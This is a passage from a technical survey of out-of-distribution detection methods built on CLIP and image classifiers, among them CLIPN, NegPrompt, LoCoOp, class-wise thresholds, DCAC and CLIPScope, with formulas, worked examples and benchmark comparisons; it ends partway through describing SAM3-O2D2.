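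The loss compares the ID classes only with one another, and no term in it concerns an image that shows none of them. CoOp can still improve detection a little. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it with 16 images per ImageNet class. Its FPR95 averages 38.9% over the usual four OOD sets, compared with 42.7% for MCM with handwritten prompts. (The paper prints an average of 51.7% for CoOp, which does not match its own figures for the four sets.)

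Miyai and colleagues date the first detectors designed for this few-image setting to June 2023 and say the setting has been the most active area of research on CLIP-based detection since then.

### CLIPN and its "no" encoder

CLIP handles negation badly, which is a problem for obvious negative prompts such as "not a photo of a boxer". Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, gave CLIP a picture of an elephant and two texts, "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog". CLIP assigned a probability of 1.00 to the first text, which is false. The word "elephant" apparently affected the result much more than the word "not".

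Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, addressed this by training a second text encoder for negated text. It starts as a copy of CLIP's own text encoder, and learned vectors take the place of phrases such as "a photo without". The image encoder and the original text encoder stay frozen. Let f be the image vector, gⱼ the ordinary text vector for class j, and hⱼ the "no" text vector for the same class. The "no" probability is

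uⱼ = exp(f·hⱼ/τ) / (exp(f·gⱼ/τ) + exp(f·hⱼ/τ))

CLIPN is trained on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, with captions in place of class names. One loss lowers the "no" probability of an image's own caption and raises that of every other caption in the batch. If a batch contains a dog photograph and another image with a caption about a dog, this loss wrongly trains the model to match the photograph with "no dog". A second loss pushes the ordinary and "no" vectors of each caption in opposite directions.

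Each "no" probability compares a class only with its own negation. An image of a dog that matches both "boxer" and "bullmastiff" can therefore have a low "no" probability for both, whereas its ordinary class probabilities must sum to one.

#### Competing-to-win and agreeing-to-differ

CLIPN has two ways to turn these probabilities into a detection score. Let pⱼ be the ordinary softmax probability of class j and ŷ the class with the largest pⱼ.

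- Competing-to-win uses s = 1 − u_ŷ, the predicted class's probability of not being negated.
- Agreeing-to-differ uses s = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − uⱼ), which includes every class.

The paper presents agreeing-to-differ as adding an "unknown" class with probability 1 − s. Because the pⱼ sum to one, this equals Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ, the average "no" probability weighted by pⱼ. The invented figures below are for a bullmastiff that the model misclassifies as a boxer by a narrow margin.

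| Class | Ordinary probability | "No" probability | Contribution to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.306 |
| Bullmastiff | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Competing-to-win uses only the boxer class, whose "no" probability is above one half, so it rejects the dog with a score of 0.40. Agreeing-to-differ gives "unknown" a probability of 0.33, which is lower than the largest class probability, 0.51, so it accepts the dog with a score of 0.67. If the two ordinary class probabilities were swapped, the competing-to-win score would rise to 0.95, but the agreeing-to-differ score would rise only to 0.68.

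Competing-to-win is therefore a class-selected score and agreeing-to-differ a pooled one. But the built-in decision of agreeing-to-differ, which spares the user from setting a threshold, still involves the winning class. It accepts an image if

Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ ≤ maxⱼ pⱼ

The rule can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a terrier matches five breeds equally, each with an ordinary probability of 0.20 and a "no" probability of 0.25. "Unknown" then gets 0.25, which is more than any breed's 0.20, so the rule rejects the terrier. Now suppose an aeroplane has an ordinary probability of 0.99 for boxer, and every class has a "no" probability of 0.95. "Unknown" gets 0.95, which is less than 0.99, so the rule accepts the aeroplane even though the "no" probabilities are strong evidence against every class.

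The printed formula may not be quite what Wang and colleagues intended. They describe the "no" texts as shrinking the class probabilities, which suggests comparing "unknown" with the largest pⱼ(1 − uⱼ). That version would reject the aeroplane, whose largest shrunken probability is only 0.05. It would also accept the misclassified bullmastiff and correct its label, because the shrunken probabilities are 0.20 for boxer and 0.47 for bullmastiff, but it would still reject the terrier. A threshold on s avoids both problems with the built-in decision, since the terrier scores 0.75 and the aeroplane 0.05.

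#### How much the choice of rule matters

Both rules use the same trained network, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score. The table gives average AUROCs from Wang and colleagues. For the last two rows, they divided the classes of one dataset into ID and OOD groups.

| ID data | Competing-to-win | Agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 86.3% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 80.2% | 90.5% |
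| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 86.6% | 89.6% |
| Some CIFAR-10 classes | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Some CIFAR-100 classes | 81.3% | 82.5% |

When one class has nearly all the ordinary probability, the two scores are almost equal. The gain from agreeing-to-differ must therefore come mainly from images where no class dominates. Some of these are ambiguous ID images like the bullmastiff. Others are OOD images that match many classes weakly, for which an average of many "no" probabilities may be more reliable than a single one. The results do not separate the gains from these two groups. The gain is largest on ImageNet, where near-ties are more likely because there are a thousand classes, although the OOD sets also differ between the rows.

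Pooling also makes the wording of the "no" phrases less important. Replacing learned phrases with handwritten ones lowered the average ImageNet AUROC with ViT-B/16 from 86.3% to 81.0% for competing-to-win, but only from 93.1% to 91.5% for agreeing-to-differ.

Unlike prompt tuning, CLIPN needs no labelled images of the ID classes. Once it is trained on captions, the user supplies only the class names. Miyai and colleagues note that this extra training takes substantial resources and makes the method harder to scale, but that the trained model works across many domains about as well as methods that use a few labelled images. Wang and colleagues are less sure that it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, which they did not test.

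### Negative prompts tied to the ID classes

An approach that takes less compute freezes CLIP's encoders and learns only the negative prompts. NegPrompt and Learning to Say No do this with labelled ID images and no OOD images. Both attach negative prompts to particular classes and use a score selected by class.

#### NegPrompt

NegPrompt, the method that Li, Pang and colleagues proposed, has two stages. It first learns an ordinary CoOp prompt and freezes it. It then learns two negative contexts and combines each of them with every class name, which gives 2,000 negative texts for ImageNet. Three losses shape the negative contexts:

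1. For each ID image, a softmax over all the negative texts should be uniform.
2. Each negative text should stay close to the positive text of its class.
3. The negative texts of one class should differ from each other.

The first loss makes the negative texts all equally similar to any given ID image. Li and colleagues describe this as pushing the texts away from the ID images, but the loss doesn't require that, since a softmax doesn't change if all the similarities rise by the same amount. It probably still helps, because the negative texts that contain "boxer" would otherwise tend to be closest to photographs of boxers. The second loss keeps the negative texts from being so far from everything that they match neither ID nor OOD images.

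Training the positive and negative prompts in two stages worked much better than training them together, with an average FPR95 of 25.9% compared with 90.1%.

At test time, the method applies a softmax over the positive and negative texts and scores the image by the largest probability of any positive prompt. As with NegLabel's words, using the largest probability instead of the sum of the positive probabilities lowers the scores of ID images that are ambiguous between classes.

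One test in the NegPrompt paper shows when this matters. Its ID classes are half of ImageNet's hunting dog breeds, and its OOD images show other four-legged animals.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 88.1% | 56.4% |
| CoOp | 88.3% | 50.8% |
| Maximum logit | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Energy score | 98.2% | 8.4% |
| CLIPN | 97.8% | 10.6% |
| NegPrompt | 98.5% | 7.6% |

MCM beats the energy score on all of ImageNet but does far worse here, most likely because the breeds are so similar that even a clear photograph of a hound may match a dozen names almost equally well. The maximum logit and the energy score can still show that the animal is a hunting dog. These two scores perform almost equally well, so summing over the classes adds very little. NegPrompt matches them even though it selects a class, presumably because its negative texts also provide a baseline for judging how well an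 image matches hunting dogs in general.

#### Learning to Say No

Learning to Say No, from Nie and colleagues, learns three separate negative prompts for each class. Its main loss teaches the negative prompts for "boxer" to match photographs of boxers less well than the other classes' negative prompts do. Another loss keeps the three prompts of a class different from each other. If P_c is a softmax over the positive texts and N_c a softmax over the negative ones, the score is

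s = max_c P_c − min_c N_c

The score thus selects a class twice, and the two classes may differ. Ambiguity between classes affects the negative term less. For example, a dog that could be a boxer or a bullmastiff should match both classes' negative prompts poorly. When there are many classes, the second low value hardly changes the share of the lowest one.

The negative term is also very small, so whether the learned negation has any real effect on the score depends on the temperature. The N_c sum to one, so the lowest of a thousand cannot exceed 0.001. At a temperature of 0.01, a clear image can have a P_c close to 1, and subtracting at most 0.001 makes almost no difference. At MCM's default of 1, both terms are around 0.001, so the subtraction can change the order of the images.

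Nie and colleagues tested the parts of the method with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data. The full method had an average FPR95 of 8.6%, and removing the negative prompts raised it to 14.9%. Learning three positive prompts instead of one did not help (15.2%), so the benefit of the negative prompts does not come simply from learning more vectors.

They also found that negative prompts had to be specific to each class. Used alone, class-specific negative prompts had an FPR95 of 21.9%, compared with 81.3% for a single context shared by all classes. Removing the class names from the specific prompts made almost no difference (22.5%). NegPrompt works well even though its classes share negative contexts. The two methods use different losses and scores, and NegPrompt also keeps each negative text close to a positive one, so a shared context may need a constraint like this to work.

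Because NegPrompt's negative contexts are shared across classes, a developer can combine them with the name of a class that had no training images. When Li and colleagues trained on only the first 10% of the ImageNet classes and then used the names of all thousand, NegPrompt's FPR95 rose from 23.0% to 25.9%, while CoOp's rose from 38.9% to 45.3%. There is no obvious way to extend a negative prompt to another class if the prompt doesn't use the class name.

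### Outliers cut from ID images

A detector can also learn negative text from parts of the ID images that do not show the object. For example, it can use the grass in a photograph of a boxer on a lawn as an outlier. This needs no additional images, but it relies on the model to find the background correctly.

#### ID-like prompts

In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) take 256 random crops of each training image and compare them with the prompt for its class. The 32 most similar crops become ID examples and the 32 least similar become outliers. Some outliers still contain part of the object or its usual surroundings. This is intentional, because the outliers should resemble difficult OOD images, such as a wolf when dog is an ID class.

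The method learns one prompt per ID class and 100 OOD prompts that contain no class names. A cross-entropy loss trains it to classify the ID crops. A second loss lowers the total probability of the ID prompts on the outliers, and a third keeps the OOD prompts different from each other. The score is the total softmax probability of the ID prompts, which is the same formula NegLabel uses.

A comparison of scores on the trained prompts gives these average FPR95s on iNaturalist, Places and textures:

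| Prompts and score | One image per class | Four images per class |
|---|---|---|
| ID prompts, MCM | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| All prompts, MCM | 44.2% | 42.5% |
| All prompts, summed ID share | 27.7% | 26.1% |

Switching from a maximum to a sum improved results much more than adding the OOD prompts did. With NegLabel's words, the same switch made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the maximum in the middle row may include the OOD prompts. An OOD image that matched one of them well would then score high, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of summing.

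Bai and colleagues also examined why their method did worse on SUN scenes, where its FPR95 was 42.0%. They checked 400 of the supposedly OOD images and found that 145 belonged to an ImageNet class. If that proportion (36%) holds for the whole set, a detector that accepts 95% of all images of ID classes should have an FPR95 of at least 34% on SUN. Several detectors have reported values below 25%, so they must be rejecting many images that show an ID class. Part of their advantage may come from rejecting scenes in general, which the benchmark counts as a success.

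#### LoCoOp and Self-Calibrated Tuning

LoCoOp finds the background in CLIP's feature map, which has one vector for each region of the image. It compares each region with the ID prompts and ranks the classes. If the image's true class is not among the top K for a region, LoCoOp treats that region as background. The loss then has two parts:

L = −log p_y + λ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The first term is CoOp's loss for the whole image. The second is the negative entropy of the class probabilities on background regions, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely. This resembles outlier exposure, with background regions such as grass serving as the outliers. LoCoOp has no negative prompts, so its score comes from the ID prompts alone.

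The background search makes mistakes. If the model does not recognise a boxer, the correct class may fall outside the top K for the region showing the boxer's head, and the search then treats that region as an outlier. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the extracted regions became less reliable as the model's uncertainty about an image grew. It also found that LoCoOp was much worse at detecting OOD images when trained on images the model was uncertain about.

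Their remedy gives each image's two loss terms different weights:

L = −(1 − p_y) log p_y + λ p_y Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the true class has a probability of 0.9, the classification term gets a weight of 0.1 and the background term 0.9, before multiplication by λ. If the true class has a probability of 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The method therefore learns about the background mainly from images it classifies well. The weights depend on the true class, which is available during training, not the predicted one.

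At test time, however, Yu and colleagues use a score called GL-MCM, which adds the largest class probability for the whole image to the largest class probability for any single region. The score therefore selects a class twice, even though training uses outliers. The regional maximum can help when the object is small, but it can also accept a street scene because one corner resembles an ID class.

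Forced prompt learning (FA, 2025) uses no outliers. It learns a prompt that describes the ID classes more fully than their names do, by requiring ID images to match it especially closely.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives results on the usual four OOD sets with CLIP's ViT-B/16. It includes negative feature tuning, which *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a remedy for the poor generalisation of tuned prompts. The result for Self-Calibrated Tuning also comes from that paper's comparison.

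| Method | Labelled images per class | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 16 | Class-selected | 91.8% | 38.9% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | None | Class-selected | 86.3% | 38.6% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | None | Pooled | 93.1% | 31.1% |
| Learning to Say No | Part of the training set | Class-selected | 93.0% | 30.2% |
| ID-like prompts | 4 | Pooled | 93.7% | 30.1% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | Class-selected | 93.5% | 28.7% |
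| Self-Calibrated Tuning | A few | Class-selected | 93.1% | 26.5% |
| NegPrompt | 16 | Class-selected | 94.8% | 23.0% |
| Negative feature tuning | 4 | Pooled | 95.1% | 22.8% |

Pooled and class-selected scores both rank near the top, so the type of score alone doesn't explain the ranking. NegLabel, which needs no labelled images or training, has an FPR95 of 25.4% and would rank third.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the figures come from different papers and training sets. In one extreme case, NegPrompt's own paper reports an FPR95 of 23.0%, but Zhu and colleagues list it at 37.3%, which would put NegPrompt near the bottom of the table.

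### Classes and styles absent from tuning

A tuned prompt can fit its training classes so closely that it works less well on others. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* had shown large gains on the training classes with its method, CoOp, but *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp's learned context generalised poorly to other classes of the same dataset. It proposed CoCoOp, in which a small network computes a vector from each image and adds it to the prompt.

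Zhu and colleagues measured the same problem for detection. They tested detectors tuned on ImageNet, without further training, with new ID classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four fine-grained datasets. They also kept the ImageNet classes but replaced the ID images with sketches, artistic renditions, unusually difficult photographs and a newer collection of ordinary photographs. The table gives average FPR95s, recalculated from the individual results because the printed averages for two of the methods are about a point too high.

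| Detector | Tuned on ImageNet | Unseen classes | Unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 45.8% | 70.8% |
| NegLabel | No | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| LoCoOp | Yes | 51.2% | 75.7% |
| ID-like prompts | Yes | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| NegPrompt | Yes | 53.7% | 65.3% |
| Self-Calibrated Tuning | Yes | 48.9% | 50.4% |
| Negative feature tuning | Yes | 35.0% | 28.1% |

On unseen classes, all four earlier tuned detectors did worse than MCM, which was untuned. ID-like prompts lost the most, perhaps because their 100 OOD prompts contain no class names, so they cannot adapt when the ID classes change. An OOD prompt learned from crops of ImageNet photographs may match one of the new ID classes.

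The results for unseen styles are weaker evidence against tuning. Three of the four earlier tuned detectors did better than MCM, Self-Calibrated Tuning by 20 points. The tuned detectors look poor mainly in comparison with NegLabel, whose FPR95 was only 30.3%. NegLabel compares each image with thousands of negative words, and a sketch of a boxer may match these words as poorly as a photograph of one does. The amount of negative text could therefore matter more here than whether the prompts are tuned.

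#### Negative feature tuning

Zhu and colleagues start from NegLabel and adjust its text vectors instead of learning new prompts. For a text vector c, the adjusted vector is

c′ = normalise(α ∘ c + β)

where α multiplies each entry of c and β shifts it. At the start, α is all ones and β all zeros, so the detector begins as NegLabel. The ID names have one pair of α and β and the 10,000 negative words have another. A small network adjusts each pair for the image at hand. The score is still the summed ID share, so it remains pooled.

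Training uses four images per class and crops them in the same way as ID-like prompts. One loss trains classification, and a second lowers the ID share of crops that do not show the object. A third, the knowledge regularisation, penalises any difference in direction between c′ and the original c, to preserve what CLIP has already learned about classes missing from the training images.

The effect of each part appears in the FPR95 on ImageNet, the tuning data, and on CIFAR-10, whose classes the detector had not seen in tuning:

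| Version | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel, no tuning | 25.4% | 12.2% |
| One α and β for all texts | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| + adjustment for each image | 25.2% | 20.4% |
| + knowledge regularisation | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| + separate α and β for negative words | 22.8% | 11.4% |

Simple tuning more than doubled the error on CIFAR-10 and barely improved results on ImageNet. Adjusting the vectors for each image reversed part of the increase in error, and regularisation reversed the rest. The final step brought most of the improvement on ImageNet, which makes sense because applying the same transformation to positive and negative text can separate them only to a limited extent.

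The average improvements over NegLabel are only 0.8 points on unseen classes and 2.1 on unseen styles. The gains of 5.4 and 16.8 points that Zhu and colleagues emphasise are relative to LAPT, another tuned detector. The remedy mainly prevents tuning from doing harm. Dropping the regularisation lowers the ImageNet FPR95 from 22.8% to 19.1%, so a developer whose ID classes will never change might reasonably choose that version.

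Negative feature tuning is fast because it works on text vectors that have already been computed. Prompts that depend on the image require a new pass through the text encoder for every input. In the paper's tests, a detector using such prompts took 936 milliseconds per image, while negative feature tuning took 22.

#### Detecting new classes before classifying them

*DeCoOp* (2024) uses detection to protect classification from the same weakness. It addresses a setting in which the user can name all the classes but has labelled images for only some of them. Separate detectors first estimate whether an image belongs to one of the classes from tuning or to a new one. Only then does a classifier choose a label. For a class y from tuning, this amounts to splitting its probability into two factors:

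p(y | x) = p(tuned | x) · p(y | x, tuned)

Classifiers with an "unknown" class make the same separation, so uncertainty between two breeds used in tuning need not affect the decision about whether a breed is new.

A separate detector does not need the final classifier's prediction, but it can still depend on a class. If it scores an image by its best match among the tuned classes, it selects its own class, and an ambiguous image can still get a lower score.

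### Near OOD inputs

Most of these results concern OOD images that look quite different from the ID classes, and learned negation has helped less when the two look similar. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on the near-OOD part of OpenOOD, a collection of standard benchmarks, with ImageNet as the ID data. The last three rows show detectors that use image classifiers instead of CLIP's text.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC |
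|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% |
| NegLabel | 76.9% |
| Negative feature tuning | 77.7% |
| Generalised entropy | 79.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.1% |
| ASH, with AugMix training | 82.2% |

ASH alters a network's features before scoring, and AugMix trains the network on altered images. All three classifier-based detectors did better than the best text-based one. Negative words accounted for nearly all of the improvement over MCM, and tuning added less than a point. The far-OOD result in the same comparison, an FPR95 of 19.1%, matches that of the version without regularisation. The near-OOD gain may therefore also come from that version, which loses some of the protection on unseen classes.

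The type of negative text seems to matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares several detectors with CIFAR-10 as near OOD data. NegLabel had an AUROC of 77.6%, lower than MCM's 83.1%, while CLIPN reached 88.7% and the paper's own method 89.7%. On house numbers, which are much further from the ID classes, NegLabel outperformed CLIPN, 93.2% to 88.2%.

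We might expect this from how the two methods represent negation. NegLabel chooses words that are distant from the ID names, so its list may well contain "aircraft" but is less likely to contain "wolf". CLIPN instead has a negation of each ID class, so a wolf can match "no husky" better than "husky" even if no word on any list describes it. On the hunting dogs, too, CLIPN and NegPrompt did far better than MCM against other four-legged animals. But this kind of negation works only if the model can detect which features of a husky the wolf lacks, and no choice of score can add that ability.

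## Methods that use the predicted class on purpose

Even a wrong predicted class can help a detector. Something in the image led to that label, and other inputs with the same label may have similar backgrounds, scores or reasons for being mislabelled. A detector that ignores the label cannot use this information.

A detector can also use the predicted class to work out what the rest of the output should look like, as GRAM does with its class ranges. *RankOOD* (2025) describes ExCeL, a score that combines the maximum logit with the order in which the other classes usually follow the predicted one. If bullmastiff usually comes second when boxer comes first, an image with boxer first and poodle second is suspicious even if its largest logit is high. Another score, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), takes the nearest-neighbour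 distance to the closest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. Like the relative Mahalanobis distance, it measures how much better the selected class fits than the alternatives. It penalises ambiguous ID inputs by design, because they are close to several classes.

### One threshold per predicted class

The simplest use of the predicted class leaves the score alone and changes the threshold. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the largest logit has a different distribution for each predicted class. A single threshold that accepts 95% of all ID inputs may therefore accept nearly everything in one class and reject a quarter of another. They set a threshold τ_c for each class c so that 95% of the ID inputs predicted as c pass, and accept a new input if

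s(x) ≥ τ_ŷ

where ŷ is its predicted class.

Suppose poodles are easy to recognise and nearly always score above 0.9, while boxers resemble bullmastiffs and often score between 0.6 and 0.8. A single threshold of 0.75 would reject many boxers. It would also accept an OOD image predicted as a poodle with a score of 0.8, although few real poodles score so low. Using a threshold of 0.9 for images predicted as poodles and 0.6 for those predicted as boxers would correct both errors.

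If the threshold is 0.6 for boxers and 0.9 for poodles, the predicted label decides whether an input with a score between them is accepted. At a score of 0.7, an ID boxer is rejected if the classifier mistakes it for a poodle, and an ID poodle is accepted only if the classifier mistakes it for a boxer. The rule is equivalent to comparing s(x) − τ_ŷ with zero, so it makes any score, including the energy score, depend on the predicted class.

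The table gives results from Guarrera and colleagues for the maximum logit. The acceptance rates are for the predicted class with the lowest rate, and the last two columns are averages over many OOD datasets.

| ID data | Lowest ID acceptance, one threshold | Lowest ID acceptance, class-wise | OOD accepted, one threshold | OOD accepted, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 94.9% | 39% | 42% |
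| Traffic signs | 75.9% | 93.3% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.8% | 93.9% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 90.0% | 57% | 65% |

The acceptance rates become much more even, but probably not as even as they appear in the table. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across classes is only 0.03 points. With about a thousand new images per class, chance alone would produce about 0.7 points, so the researchers probably set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure acceptance.

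The drawback is clearest on ImageNet, where class-wise thresholds accept 8 percentage points more of the OOD inputs. If a class's ID inputs score low, accepting 95% of them requires a low threshold, which also lets through OOD inputs predicted to be in that class. To accept as few OOD inputs as possible at a given overall ID acceptance rate, a developer would instead set the thresholds so that lowering any of them slightly would let in the same number of extra OOD inputs per extra ID input. This generally gives classes different ID acceptance rates, and it requires knowing how OOD inputs score.

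Guarrera and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because accepting all ID classes at the same rate protects against label shift, a change in how common those classes are. With a single threshold, a system that mostly receives images from the ImageNet class with the lowest acceptance rate would reject 27% of them instead of the intended 5%. Class-wise thresholds should keep the rejection rate near 5% whatever the mix of classes.

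This protection is exact only if the classifier makes no mistakes, because the thresholds are set for each predicted class, while label shift changes how common the true classes are. Suppose that of every 100 dogs the classifier predicts are boxers, 95 are boxers and five are bullmastiffs. If the detector rejects 30% of those bullmastiffs and 3.7% of the boxers, it rejects 5% overall. If bullmastiffs become ten times as common, the group will contain 95 boxers and 50 bullmastiffs, and the detector will reject about 13% of it.

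Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes are another limitation. If a developer has 50 validation images of a class, only two or three of them determine that class's threshold.

### Caches of uncertain test inputs

DCAC (Dynamic Class-Aware Cache) uses the predicted class as information about OOD inputs, whereas class-wise thresholds use it as information about ID inputs. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared OOD images that received the same predicted class. On average, for both a ResNet-50 and CLIP, those with uncertain predictions resembled those with confident predictions more than they resembled ID images predicted as that class. This may be because the classifier associates a class with a background, so different OOD images with that background get the same label.

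An uncertain OOD image, which is easy to catch, can therefore help expose a confident one. For each test image, DCAC works as follows:

1. It computes the features z, the logits f, the softmax probabilities p and their entropy, which is high when the prediction is uncertain.
2. If the entropy exceeds that of 95% of the ID training images, it stores z and p in a cache for the predicted class. On ImageNet, each cache holds 20 images, and a new image replaces the oldest.
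3. It computes the cosine similarity between the test image and every cached image, in all the caches.
4. It multiplies each cached image's probabilities by its similarity, adds up the results and subtracts them from the logits.

If zᵢ and pᵢ are the features and probabilities of the i-th cached image, the new logits are

f′ = f − α Σᵢ cos(z, zᵢ) pᵢ

The method keeps only the 20 largest entries of each pᵢ and sets α to 0.9 on ImageNet. f′ can then replace the logits in any score that uses them.

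Suppose the boxer cache contains 20 aeroplane images, each given probabilities of 0.5 for boxer, 0.3 for bullmastiff and 0.2 for poodle. The classifier is more confident about another aeroplane image and a clear image of a boxer, and gives both logits of 9, 5 and 3 for the same classes. The aeroplane image has a similarity of 0.9 to the cached images, and the boxer image 0.3.

| Input | Original logits | New logits | Original MSP | New MSP |
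|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident aeroplane | 9, 5, 3 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Clear boxer | 9, 5, 3 | 6.3, 3.4, 1.9 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

No score computed from the original logits could separate the two images, while the new logits separate them clearly. But if the cache contained 20 ambiguous boxers instead of aeroplanes, with the same probabilities, the clear boxer would probably lose the most. This can happen because about 5% of the ID training images exceed the entropy threshold, and the share is probably higher among the test images.

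#### Results and the role of the label

DCAC improved every base detector in these ImageNet tests. ASH-S is a version of ASH, and CSP is a CLIP-based detector that uses negative text. The first two rows show averages over the usual four OOD sets.

| Base detector | OOD data | FPR95 | FPR95 with DCAC | AUROC | AUROC with DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | Usual four sets | 22.8% | 16.3% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
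| CSP | Usual four sets | 17.5% | 14.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| ASH-S | NINCO (near) | 65.0% | 63.4% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| ASH-S | SSB-Hard (near) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 81.3% |
| CSP | NINCO (near) | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| CSP | SSB-Hard (near) | 82.7% | 78.9% | 71.9% | 76.1% |

Much of the gain may come from access to earlier test images, which detectors that update their prototypes at test time also have. To isolate the benefit of sorting images by class, Wu and colleagues compared DCAC with a single cache of 20,000 images that did not use the predicted class. They presented textures, plants and two sets of scenes one after another, and DCAC did better throughout. They explain that landscapes can fill the single cache and distort the scores when the next type of image arrives, whereas DCAC stores at most 20 images for each class.

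This suggests that the predicted class is useful mainly for keeping the stored images varied. The labels don't have to be correct for that, and grouping the images by their features might work just as well. The formula also supports this, because step 3 searches all the caches. A boxer mislabelled as a bullmastiff is therefore still compared with the same images. The predicted class determines which cache an uncertain image is stored in, but this affects the comparison only once that cache is full and the new image replaces an older one.

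The contents of the caches matter more. With MCM as the base detector, starting with empty caches gave an average FPR95 of 24.3%. Pre-filling them with OOD images from the test sets lowered this to 21.5%, but pre-filling them with uncertain crops of ID images raised it to 25.8%. Performance was also unstable over the first few batches of 512 images, especially when the caches started empty.

### Dividing by how often a class is predicted

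CLIPScope keeps even less information about earlier inputs, just the number of times each class has been predicted. Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, use the score

s(x) = p₁p₂ / p₀

Here p₁ is MCM at a temperature of 0.01, and p₂ is the summed ID share, computed with 10,000 WordNet nouns as negative labels. Half of these nouns are the closest to the ID names, and half are the most distant. The product p₁p₂ is therefore the largest ID share discussed earlier. The new part is p₀, the share of inputs so far assigned to the current input's predicted class. Every class starts with a count of one, so p₀ is never zero.

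With a thousand classes, the counts add up to 2,000 after a thousand inputs. If the classifier has labelled 39 landscapes "valley", that class has a count of 40 and a p₀ of 0.02. A dog breed predicted once has a p₀ of 0.001. Another landscape with a largest ID share of 0.9 for "valley" then scores 45, while an ambiguous dog image with a largest share of 0.45 for that breed scores 450.

The division is based on Bayes' rule:

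P(ID | ŷ) = P(ŷ | ID) · P(ID) / P(ŷ)

If the ID inputs are spread evenly over the classes, P(ŷ | ID) is about the same for every class. A class that is predicted unusually often must then contain many OOD inputs, so dividing by P(ŷ) is justified. CLIPScope applies the rule only approximately, because it replaces P(ŷ | ID), a frequency over all ID inputs, with the model's confidence about one image.

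Fu and colleagues give a different reason, which is that OOD inputs fall into each class in proportion to how often that class is predicted overall. If this were true, every predicted class would contain the same share of OOD inputs, and p₀ would not help determine whether an input is OOD. They report in their appendix that the share varies greatly between classes, which contradicts the premise but helps explain why the method works.

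The effect of p₀ is large. These are average FPR95s on the usual four OOD sets with ImageNet as the ID data, calculated from the paper's results for each set:

| Score before division | Without p₀ | Divided by p₀ |
|---|---|---|
| MCM at τ = 0.01 (p₁) | 61.6% | 22.2% |
| Summed ID share (p₂) | 43.1% | 23.0% |
| Largest ID share (p₁p₂) | 35.4% | 20.9% |

Dividing MCM by p₀ gives a lower FPR95 than NegLabel's 25.4%, even without negative words. Dividing the summed share by p₀ also helps a lot, although the summed share doesn't select a class by itself. The predicted class therefore provides information that pooling discards.

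Some of this information comes from the benchmark, where ID classes are equally common and each OOD set contains many similar images. If a kennel's photos were mostly of boxers, the method would lower the boxers' scores because the classifier would predict "boxer" so often. When Fu and colleagues used ID images from only 10, 20 or 100 classes but kept all 1,000 class names, the AUROC fell from 96.0% to between 93.3% and 94.9%. Class-wise thresholds are meant to withstand such changes in how common each class is.

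The order of the inputs also affected the average FPR95, which was 18.9% when all the OOD images came first, 20.9% in random order and 22.9% when the ID images came first. A wrong class prediction can help or hurt an ID input, depending on whether the wrong class is rarer or more common than the right one.

### Objects that already have a label

An object detector finds several objects in one image and returns a box and a class for each. Detecting OOD objects means deciding, for example, whether a box labelled "cow" contains an object from any of the trained classes. The predicted class is hard to avoid because the detector normally reports a box only if some trained class fits its contents well enough. The label therefore affects which objects get a score, even if the score is computed without it.

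Many methods check whether the predicted class matches the object. RONIN uses an image generator to redraw the contents of a detected box as the predicted class, then compares the result with the original. If a box labelled "cow" contains an elephant, the two images should differ. After tuning on a few labelled examples, RUNA and UNI-OOD compare the object's features with the text of its predicted class.

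#### SAM3-O2D2

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, check the label with a second model, SAM 3. This segmentation model takes a word or phrase and finds the matching objects in an image. Neither model needs further training. The method works as follows:

1. The object detector returns boxes with predicted classes.
2. SAM 3 receives the name of each predicted class once, and returns its own boxes for that class, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.
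3. For each box from the detector, the method keeps the SAM 3 boxes of the same class that overlap it enough. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and requires at least 0.2.
4. The score is the highest confidence among the boxes that remain. If none remain, the object is OOD.

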